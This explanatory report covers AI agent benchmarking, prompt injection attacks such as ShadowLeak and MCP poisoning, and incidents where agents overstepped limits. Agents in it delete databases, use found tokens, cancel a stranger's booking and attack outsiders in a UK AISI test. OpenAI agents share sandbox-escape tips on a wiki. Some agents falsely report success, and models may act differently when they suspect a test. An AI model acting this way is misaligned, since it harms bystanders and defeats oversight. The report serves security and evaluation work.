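Researchers disagree about whether a model deserves credit for results it achieves only with help. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI systems with people on ten kinds of mental ability and warns that a system's strengths or outside aids can hide its gaps. For example, a very long context can stand in for lasting memory, and a search tool can stand in for reliable recall. On this view, an evaluator should look for the gaps an aid may hide.

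The opposing view judges the whole system. It has roots in *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto writes addresses in a notebook and looks them up, while another person, Inga, remembers them. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it counts as part of his mind. They attach conditions, including that Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

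GPT-6 Astra's scores at maximum effort, 62.7% and 98.6%, are a good test of both views. The difference between them fits Hendrycks and colleagues' concern well. The model keeps nothing between requests unless the harness stores it, and the adapter hides this weakness. When the harness stores less, the score falls by about 36 points.

A defender of the whole-system view can reply that the stored reasoning is much like Otto's notebook. The model produced it, has it at every move and uses it without being told to. The people who played the games for comparison also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter arguably makes the model's situation more like theirs.

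Neither view settles the question, because even the standard harness stores the model's notes, and the model couldn't play at all without a harness. "The model's own ability" therefore always means its ability in some minimal setup that somebody has to choose. ARC Prize justifies its choice by its belief that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions, which is reasonable but not a neutral fact about the model.

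Evaluating the system as a whole can credit the model with ability that its tools supplied. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. Writing those programs took ability, but if a developer had supplied them, the system might have scored just as well and the score would have revealed much less about the model. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and points out that the human players had no code interpreter.

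Judging the model apart from its tools shows what it could still do if a tool failed or was removed, or if the model moved to another product. Researchers need to know this when they compare models or decide what to train next. Judging the whole system shows what a product will do as configured, which is what a buyer wants to know. Risk assessment should also start with the whole system, because a stolen password does the same damage whether the model guessed it or a tool found it.

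Which of the two scores better fits a particular deployment depends on whether the aid will be available, which is Clark and Chalmers's first condition. OpenAI uses both memory settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so the 98.6% is the better guide for people who use those products. A developer whose own harness discards the reasoning can expect a score closer to the 62.7%.

### What a report of a score must state

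Even the same model on the same exam can appear with different scores. For Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI's table has 65.0% and Anthropic's has 65.6%. A difference that small could be chance, but readers can only rule out a difference in setup if both reports describe the setup in full. A report should state at least six things:

- The model, with its exact version, effort setting and safeguards. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained network, but on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1 they scored 84.3% and 88.0%, because Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable's safety filter intervenes.
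- The harness, including what it keeps between steps and whether it runs one agent or several. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* is a good model to follow, since it identifies the harness behind each type of result.
- The tools, by name and version, with the descriptions the model read. "With tools" is not enough, because it could mean a calculator or a whole computer.
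- The permissions, meaning which sites, files and accounts the tools could reach, what the evaluator blocked, and whether a person approved any steps.
- The budget in tokens, steps, time and money. LLM Reference lists one run of Humanity's Last Exam with the same four tools and the same grading model as the Mythos Preview run, but with a limit of 1 million tokens instead of 3 million.
- The number of attempts at each task and how they were combined. OpenAI reports the highest score at any effort setting, which is why its figure for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 is 99.9%, from the high setting, when the maximum setting scored 98.6%.

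## Attacks and misuse through an agent's tools

The tests described so far measure how well an agent carries out legitimate requests. An attacker can turn the same ability against the agent's user, and an operator can use it against other people. *How are AI agents used?* argues that the model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. In simulations, for example, email tools have allowed misaligned agents (those whose goals differ from what people intended) to blackmail their users.

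By this argument, if two agents run on the same model and one has all the other's tools plus a payment tool, the one with the payment tool can do all the harm the other can and can also lose money. We can't measure risk by counting tools, though, since fifty tools that read weather data may add less risk than one that pays invoices. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, add that each new capability gives attackers another way in. They regard tool use as the main way agents cause real-world harm.

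### Persuasion without action tools

One objection is that a chatbot with no tools can still do harm by persuading people. If it convinces a bookkeeper to pay a false invoice, the firm loses as much as if an agent had paid it. Stein partly agrees, noting that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot act itself.

The objection is right that removing every action tool doesn't make a system safe. But access still matters, because the chatbot's words did damage only through the bookkeeper's access to the bank account. A bookkeeper can also refuse, or phone the supplier to check.

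Tools also affect how many people a system can try to persuade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a simulated social media campaign lasting several weeks, in which the agent had tools to create accounts, post messages and track the response. It had to obtain phone numbers and email addresses for the accounts, and the simulated platforms banned some of the accounts. A version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests scored 23.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage voters and 26 on one to inflame social divisions. Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction.

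These scores measure how well the agent ran a campaign. No real voter read the posts, so the scores aren't evidence that the posts would have persuaded anyone. But much of the work was getting and keeping accounts, which a chatbot without tools can't do.

The argument is also weak because it treats a model's tendencies and its tools as separate. A tool that reads outside text can change what the model attempts, because the text may contain instructions.

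### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. If the attack succeeds, the model follows those instructions as if they had come from its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's computer, or even to know who the user is. As Anthropic points out, one public web page can compromise any agent that processes it.

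The attack is possible because the model receives instructions and content in the same sequence of text. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the harness puts the request and the email together. It marks which part came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to respect those marks. This training makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but doesn't guarantee that it will ignore them.

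Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the term "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so developers have to rely on training and filters.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users themselves trick a model into breaking its developer's rules. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two may dismiss both as chatbots saying embarrassing things, and overlook a threat to their customers' data.

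Reading tools expose an agent to these attacks, and the damage usually happens through action tools. An agent that browses the open web will encounter more hostile text than one that reads only a company handbook. If that text influences an agent that can send cryptocurrency, the agent can lose money immediately, while an agent that can only write a summary can mislead its reader. Stein reports that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

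Memory can make an attack last longer. Wibowo and Polyzos describe how false or malicious records in an agent's long-term memory can influence its later actions. If an agent has copied an attacker's instruction from an email into its notes, deleting the email won't remove the instruction from the notes.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

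- The agent can access private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data.

A single email tool can meet all three conditions. The mailbox contains private messages, anyone can send messages to it, and the agent can forward what it finds. The office assistant described earlier met the conditions in several ways.

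Most deployed agents seem to be in a similar position. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on an assessment of 100 commercial and publicly available agents, which scored how exposed each agent was, how much damage it could do and how well its controls would contain that damage. Nearly all the agents met the conditions under which a single hostile document could take them over, although an attack on any one of them might still fail.

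The three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or make a payment needs the agent to read untrusted content and have a suitable action tool, but doesn't need a way to send data out. Evaluators should still check for these other kinds of damage even if one of the three conditions is missing.

### The Gmail flaw in ChatGPT's deep research

In September 2025 the security company Radware disclosed a flaw in ChatGPT's deep research mode. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, one crafted email could make the agent leak sensitive data from a user's inbox if the user had connected Gmail and the agent could browse the web. The email's instructions were invisible to a person, for example white text on a white background, but the agent still read them.

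The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer or company network had nothing to detect. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) reports that Radware told OpenAI about the flaw on June 18 and that OpenAI fixed it in early August. The OECD's incident entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft*, lists no confirmed theft, but an AI system wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence that none took place.

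All three of Willison's conditions were present. The inbox contained both the private data and the untrusted content, and web access let the system send data out, because any request for a web page also sends information to whoever runs the site. This is easy to miss because people think of browsing as reading. NIST's classification by permission and environment lists deep research as an example of a read-only system, yet this one could leak an inbox without any tool for sending messages.

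Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found similar flaws by June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which an attacker could send data out. A vendor can't do this for a user who connects a mailbox from one company to a browser from another.

### Tools supplied by strangers

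Whoever runs an MCP server writes its tools' descriptions and results, so a stranger's weather server could include instructions about the user's email tool, even though a different company supplies that tool.

Once an agent trusts one server's output, instructions in that output can affect all the agent's later calls, including those to uncompromised servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, calls this mechanism cascading trust. An uncompromised server has no obvious basis for refusing such a call, because the call is correctly formed and comes from an agent with valid permissions.

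A reputable supplier isn't complete protection either, because its server can still deliver text from strangers. In a 2025 case, researchers found that GitHub's official MCP server met all three of Willison's conditions by itself. It could read public issues (reports that anyone can file about a piece of software), read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code). An attacker could hide instructions in an issue, and the agent could then expose private code in a pull request.

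Suppliers can also change a tool after the user has approved it, which security specialists call a "rug pull" when the change is malicious. Liu and colleagues found that tools change often, and most changes are presumably innocent, which makes a malicious one harder to notice. Dhamsania reports that Microsoft recommends keeping a registry of approved tool definitions and raising an alert when one changes. This would catch a changed description, but not changed code on a remote server if the description stays the same.

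Tools also create risks that don't involve hidden instructions. The first version of MCP had no authorisation framework, so each developer decided how a server should check who was calling it. The protocol gained a framework in March 2025, and three later revisions have tightened it, most recently in July 2026. Servers from the first year may still rely on the old assumptions. The software security organisation OWASP lists ten main risks of MCP, and by Dhamsania's account only two of them concern the text that an agent reads. The rest involve things like credentials, permissions and identity, so most of the risks would remain even if a model resisted every injection.

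Dhamsania also cites a test by Palo Alto Networks in which attacks succeeded 78.3% of the time against an agent connected to five servers. The article takes this figure from another company's blog and doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for any particular product.

### How often attacks succeed

An attacker needs to succeed only once, so the relevant measure is pass@k from the attacker's side, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q* of success, this would be

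$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

In one test in the Claude Opus 5 system card, a single attack attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Attacks evidently succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail repeatedly in others. Deployers should therefore look for a rate measured over many attempts rather than calculate the risk from a single-attempt rate.

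That test, from Gray Swan, consists of attacks that people devised in a competition, chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic used 1,130 of them and ran its own models without their additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for its new model, with safeguards, on a different set of 1,810 attacks from the same source. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, tests attacks hidden in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which presumably means five attempts.

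| Model | Anthropic's card, 15 attempts | OpenAI's card, 15 attempts | PromptArmor, k=5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% |

The figures are comparable only within a column. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, for example, ranges from 20.0% to 33.3% across the three columns. Astra did slightly better than Opus 5 in PromptArmor's test, but a buyer who compared Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5%, which come from different columns, might conclude that Astra is four times as easy to attack. The margins of error in PromptArmor's test are about four percentage points for each model, so the order of the two remains uncertain. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much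 too large to be due to chance.

Newer models usually resist attacks better, but not always. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro 50.0% of the time, compared with 31.4% for the earlier Kimi K3.

Dingeto and Leeney (2026) found much higher rates, from 32% to 81%, for eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with no guard in place. Their test, AgentRedBench, has 215 scenarios involving 24 workplace services, such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. A language model writes new attacks during the test, and the scenarios leave it unclear exactly what the user has authorised, as real office instructions often do. This ambiguity probably explains part of the difference, because an agent can't easily recognise an unauthorised request without knowing what is authorised.

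### What the rates leave out

Attack success rates on older tests have fallen quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which attackers made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3%. The organisers used these data to build a test whose attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents they tried. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped using that test because nearly all the attacks failed against its models. But a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist once developers can train against it. Dziemian (2026) summarises a newer competition in which 464 people made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model was successfully attacked at least once.

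Adaptive attacks, which the attacker changes when they fail, are a harder test. The table shows Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning. In the tests reported in the last column, coding and screen control had probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser also had a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
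|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Screen control | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded on only 0.56% of attempts, but over 200 attempts they broke a third of the coding scenarios. The number of attempts mattered even more for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against it succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

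In the browser test, the safeguards made more difference than the choice of model. Without them, attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 and in 11 against Opus 5. No attack succeeded against either model when the safeguards were on, though zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. A company that runs one of these models in its own harness doesn't automatically get the same protection, so the results without safeguards are the relevant ones unless it adds its own.

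These tests favour the attacker in some ways. The attacking software could practise on the same scenarios, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each attempt. But a real attacker can reach many agents at once. In the Gray Swan test, single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, if 10,000 agents read a page containing an attack, about 20 of them would follow its instructions.

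Developers' own tests can also overstate the robustness of a model trained against the same kind of attack. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and OpenAI also used the same approach to train Astra. The 8.5% from Gray Swan's attacks is therefore better evidence of how Astra would do against outside attackers, although that test also allows more attempts.

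### Operators who misuse their own agents

Sometimes the person giving the agent its instructions is the attacker. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The operators presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and divided it into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's reports of success were sometimes false, so the operators had to check its results.

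Willison's three conditions don't help against this kind of misuse, because the operator chooses the tools and wants them to work. Withholding the tools would also be impractical. Stein cites espionage in 2025 as a misuse of general-purpose tools for running code, and programmers need those tools for ordinary work. Narrower tools, such as those for guessing passwords, could make crime even cheaper if many people adopted them.

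The model's refusals are therefore an important barrier, and evaluators can test them. Anthropic gave its models the standard Claude Code tools and tested them on 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, running each request ten times. The malicious requests included writing malware and building software that monitors people without their consent, and the legitimate ones included testing a website for weaknesses.

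| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 99.8% |

Sonnet 5's refusal rate on malicious requests was about three percentage points higher than Opus 5's, but its completion rate on legitimate requests was eight points lower. A model could reach 100% in the first column by refusing everything, so the two columns should be read together. The test left out additional safeguards that a deployed product may have, which could stop some of the requests the models accepted.

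Refusals also depend on the kind of task. A separate test gave models screen and command-line tools and 112 harmful tasks, such as compiling information on private individuals. Opus 5 refused 93.8% and Opus 4.8 refused 81.7%. The fully trained models also refused to run the simulated influence campaigns.

None of these results shows how a model would respond to an operator who splits a harmful job into innocent-looking parts, as in the espionage campaign. A model asked to scan a network, for example, often can't tell whether the operator owns the network or is attacking someone else's. Detecting the pattern requires looking across many requests, which the provider of a hosted model can do more easily than the model can within one task.

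That barrier is weaker when the operator has a copy of the model. Wibowo and Polyzos note that further training on very few examples can severely damage a model's safety training. An operator who runs the altered copy on private machines also escapes the provider's monitoring. Stein suggests watching for a rise in downloads of tools for crime, as an early sign of what criminals can do. Tracking downloads could reveal a popular public tool, but not one that an agent wrote for its operator's private use.

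## Errors and unauthorised actions by agents with tools

An agent can do serious damage even if nobody attacks it and its operator means no harm. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein cites agents that mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, and attributes this damage to irreversible actions that their tools allowed.

News reports often call any such agent "rogue", but the cases differ in what went wrong:

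- In a mistaken action, the agent uses access that somebody gave it but picks the wrong target or enters the wrong value. The result isn't what the agent was trying to achieve.
- In an unwanted action, the agent uses the access it has and does what it set out to do, but the person it works for would have refused.
- An agent uses an ungranted resource when it operates an account, password, file or website without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

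| Kind of harm | Example with the calendar assistant | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken action | It moves the wrong meeting | The ID or value in the call doesn't match the agent's stated plan or an earlier result |
| Unwanted action | It moves the right meeting, and cancels another to make room | The call matches the agent's plan, but nothing in the user's instructions supports that step |
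| Ungranted resource | It finds a colleague's password in a shared file and edits the colleague's calendar | The call uses a credential, account or address that is not in the inventory, often soon after a refusal |

The service that receives the call usually can't distinguish these cases, because the call is valid in all three. An investigator has to compare the record of calls with the user's instructions and the inventory. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for this comparison. Fortune (2025) quotes the user of a Replit coding agent who believed the agent when it said it had deleted a database and later found the statement was wrong.

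### A deleted course database

On February 26, 2026, a coding agent deleted the system behind an online course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev, described the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata.

Grigorev asked Claude Code to move a different, smaller website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although Claude advised keeping them separate. The agent could therefore change the live platform while working on the new site. It could also run Terraform's commands, including the one that deletes everything in that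 file.

Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. It then said that deleting the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler", and ran `terraform destroy`. Because the state file now described the live platform, Terraform deleted the database, the network and the servers.

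Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates. Terraform created them because the state file was missing, then deleted more than the duplicates because the agent had put the old state file back. The agent's reason for using Terraform would have been sound if that file had listed only the duplicates. The warning sign in the log was therefore the replacement of the file, one step before the destructive command. Grigorev blames himself for letting an agent run such commands and now runs them himself.

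The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded to a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a backup copy that was not visible in his account and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including a table with 1,943,200 rows. The recovery depended on a copy he didn't know about. An inventory that marks an action as reversible "where backups exist" should therefore also record whether the agent can delete the backups and whether anyone has tried restoring one.

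A similar-looking case involved a resource the agent had not been granted. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account, and nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The call looked to Railway's software like any other authorised request, but PocketOS could have spotted the problem from the token, because the agent's task did not require it.

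According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder reported a 30-hour outage and the loss of all the database's backups. Railway later recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the backups had only looked unavailable. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, since its own service deleted the database immediately, with no way to undo it. Deletions made through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period, which the company has since extended to deletions requested by software.

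### Messages nobody wanted

Unwanted actions can be hard to find in a log because every call may be valid and consistent with the agent's plan. Sometimes the only visible sign is the number of calls. Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave an agent access to iMessage. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife. It also messaged random contacts.

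Boyd had given the agent the messaging tool, so it didn't need to get around any restriction. He blamed hastily assembled software. A full log could show whether the model chose to send each message or the harness kept repeating one call. If the harness repeated the call, the error was in the harness and the model may have done nothing wrong. Whoever fixes the system needs to know which happened, but the recipients got the same messages in both cases.

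### The gym waitlist

In April 2026, a Melbourne man named Andrew, who works in the AI business, asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular pilates class. The case became public in August and was widely reported. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness that takes requests through WhatsApp. According to Sigmalive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, Andrew had already used the assistant for email, his calendar and restaurant bookings.

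The agent booked the class and found that it could also book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on a waitlist and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent replied that it had tested whether it could cancel other people's reservations by cancelling that of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* gives the fullest account of what followed. Andrew told the agent to undo the change, but it couldn't put the stranger back. The booking service checked whose account was involved when somebody made a booking or joined a waitlist, but not when somebody cancelled, which is why the agent had been able to remove them. The stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue, and nobody appears to have told them. Andrew then had the agent email the software's supplier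 about the flaw, and approved the message before it was sent.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intention. On this reading, the cancellation was an action Andrew didn't want. But the place on the waitlist belonged to somebody else, so Andrew could not have authorised the cancellation even if he had wanted it. The agent used a resource it had not been granted, even though the service accepted the call. In general, an operator's permission to use a website doesn't include permission to change what belongs to its other users.

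### Who was at fault and who is liable

The security researcher Florian Roth held Andrew responsible, since he had asked to reach first place although the gym offered no legitimate way to jump the queue. The opposing view is that the agent overstepped unprompted. The Next Web, citing the original report by ABC News, places the first cancellation before Andrew's request. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* and the BBC report place it afterwards. The agent's message that Andrew had moved up "already" fits either order, but a log with the time of each call would show which came first.

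Even if Andrew asked first, Roth's argument is only partly convincing. Someone who asks a friend to get them to the top of a waitlist would expect the friend to phone the gym, not to remove a stranger. But Andrew already knew that the agent could book beyond the gym's limit, so he had some reason to expect it to get around other rules. The gym's software supplier is also partly at fault, because its service should have checked who owned a booking before cancelling it.

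Legal liability is less clear. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer, told ABC News that software can't be liable because it is not a legal person. His list of candidates includes the user (here, Andrew), the designer of the agent software (the people behind OpenClaw), the developer of the model (Anthropic) and even the operator of the vulnerable system (the gym or its supplier). Under current law, an individual could be liable for recklessness, and a business for providing a faulty service. The answer would depend on what the user authorised, which risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce.

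Criminal law has a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya discusses a 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and asks whether the UK could prosecute comparable conduct. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person's intent, so if nobody intended an agent to break in, there may be no one to convict. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and assign their tasks. His argument is a reason to hold someone liable, but it doesn't settle how to divide liability between the user and the companies.

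### Nineteen actions in a British security test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. The agents' task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. Some used their internet access to act against real people and organisations that had no part in the test, though none broke out of their sandbox.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure one of its maintainers to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent real people messages and files, some of which were harmful, and left accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm. It says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases,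 because people's vigilance prevented damage that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped.

The overall figure of 10 runs in 122, or 8%, hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions in the nine Mythos 5 runs came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents reused what it had left behind. The runs are therefore not independent, and the 21% is a poor estimate of how often a fresh agent would do the same.

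Experts disagree about how much the test conditions explain the attacks. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute likewise told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety research organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because models from several developers have behaved similarly even though those developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

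The conditions made the actions possible but don't fully explain them. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still acted against outsiders. The five other models had clean records, which may reflect better behaviour or only lower capability.

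### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

DseWiki is a largely dormant German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In May and June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there under 3,700 names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They used it as a message board to share answers to tests and ways around their restrictions. Reuters, which broke the story, reported more than 15,000 edits. One edit can contain several messages, which may explain the difference.

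The first posts were arguably permitted because the wiki is open to everyone, but that doesn't justify the later ones. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator began removing the posts on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. On June 19 they noticed the deletions, which were clear evidence that the site's moderators objected, but they started making backup copies and continued to post.

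The evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI goes beyond their names, which would be weak evidence alone. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after people or organisations linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and that OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters had reported it. The company described the behaviour as misalignment. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not say when.

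Volunteers have since looked for similar traces elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, but most of the finds are small, and the volunteers have not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) covers one of the better-described cases, in which agents queried an FBI site for crime statistics with access keys that other people had left exposed. The statistics were public, but no one had granted the agents use of the keys.

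Another OpenAI agent reportedly gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching public spending on medicine. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* describes the case and lists it under June 18, 2026. The Department of Home Affairs later issued a mandatory direction to government bodies, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026).

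The owners of the wiki and the portal had never chosen to deploy an agent, so they had no inventory or transcript to consult. They depended on the company that ran the agents or on outside researchers to find out what had happened.

### What a low rate in tests can show

An evaluator can test how often a model uses resources without permission by leaving credentials or files within its reach and counting the scenarios in which it uses them. Suppose an older model does so in 40% of scenarios and a newer one in 3%. A deployer needs to know whether that difference would carry over to real work.

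Even a rate of 3% would matter if agents were widely used. As Stein notes, many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model affects every agent built on it. But the rate applies to scenarios designed to give agents an opportunity to act without authorisation, and most office tasks presumably offer fewer such opportunities.

A low rate is also weaker evidence if the model suspected a test, because a model may behave differently when it expects somebody to be checking. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, *t* its rate of unauthorised actions in those runs, and *u* its rate in the others. The measured rate is then

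$$m = s\,t + (1 - s)\,u$$

A deployer mainly wants to know *u*, the rate of unauthorised actions when the model does not suspect a test, because a model doing ordinary work has less reason to suspect one. Suppose the measured rate, *m*, is 3%, as for the newer model, and the model suspects a test in 96% of runs (*s*). If suspicion makes no difference, *u* is also 3%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the unauthorised actions come from the remaining 4% of runs, and *u* is 0.03/0.04, or 75%. These figures are invented, and a real model's rate need not be close to 75%, but they show that a low measured rate does not rule out a high *u* when the model suspects a test in nearly every run. If the older model was less suspicious, part of the fall from 40% may come from the newer model recognising the test.

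An agent that suspects it is in a simulation could also behave worse. It may attack a real person because it believes nobody real is involved. UK AISI has not established how far this explains its own incident and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

An evaluator can compare the runs in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. If the model mentioned a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 would remain without a mention, and even if none of those contained an unauthorised action, the true rate could still be about 7%. The model may also suspect a test without writing it down. Logs from ordinary work avoid much of this problem, but public incident reports don't include the number of tasks agents completed without trouble, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. A deployer can calculate a rate for its own agents by counting every task, including those that caused no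 complaint.

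## Deciding which tools to grant

Under the standard rule, least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires, and only for as long as the task lasts. The rule is hard to apply because most restrictions also stop the agent from doing something useful.

The decision has three steps:

1. State the task, including the parts that people will keep doing themselves.
2. Find the smallest set of tools that can do it.
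3. For each tool, choose its permission, credentials, spending limit, need for approval, record of use and means of undoing.

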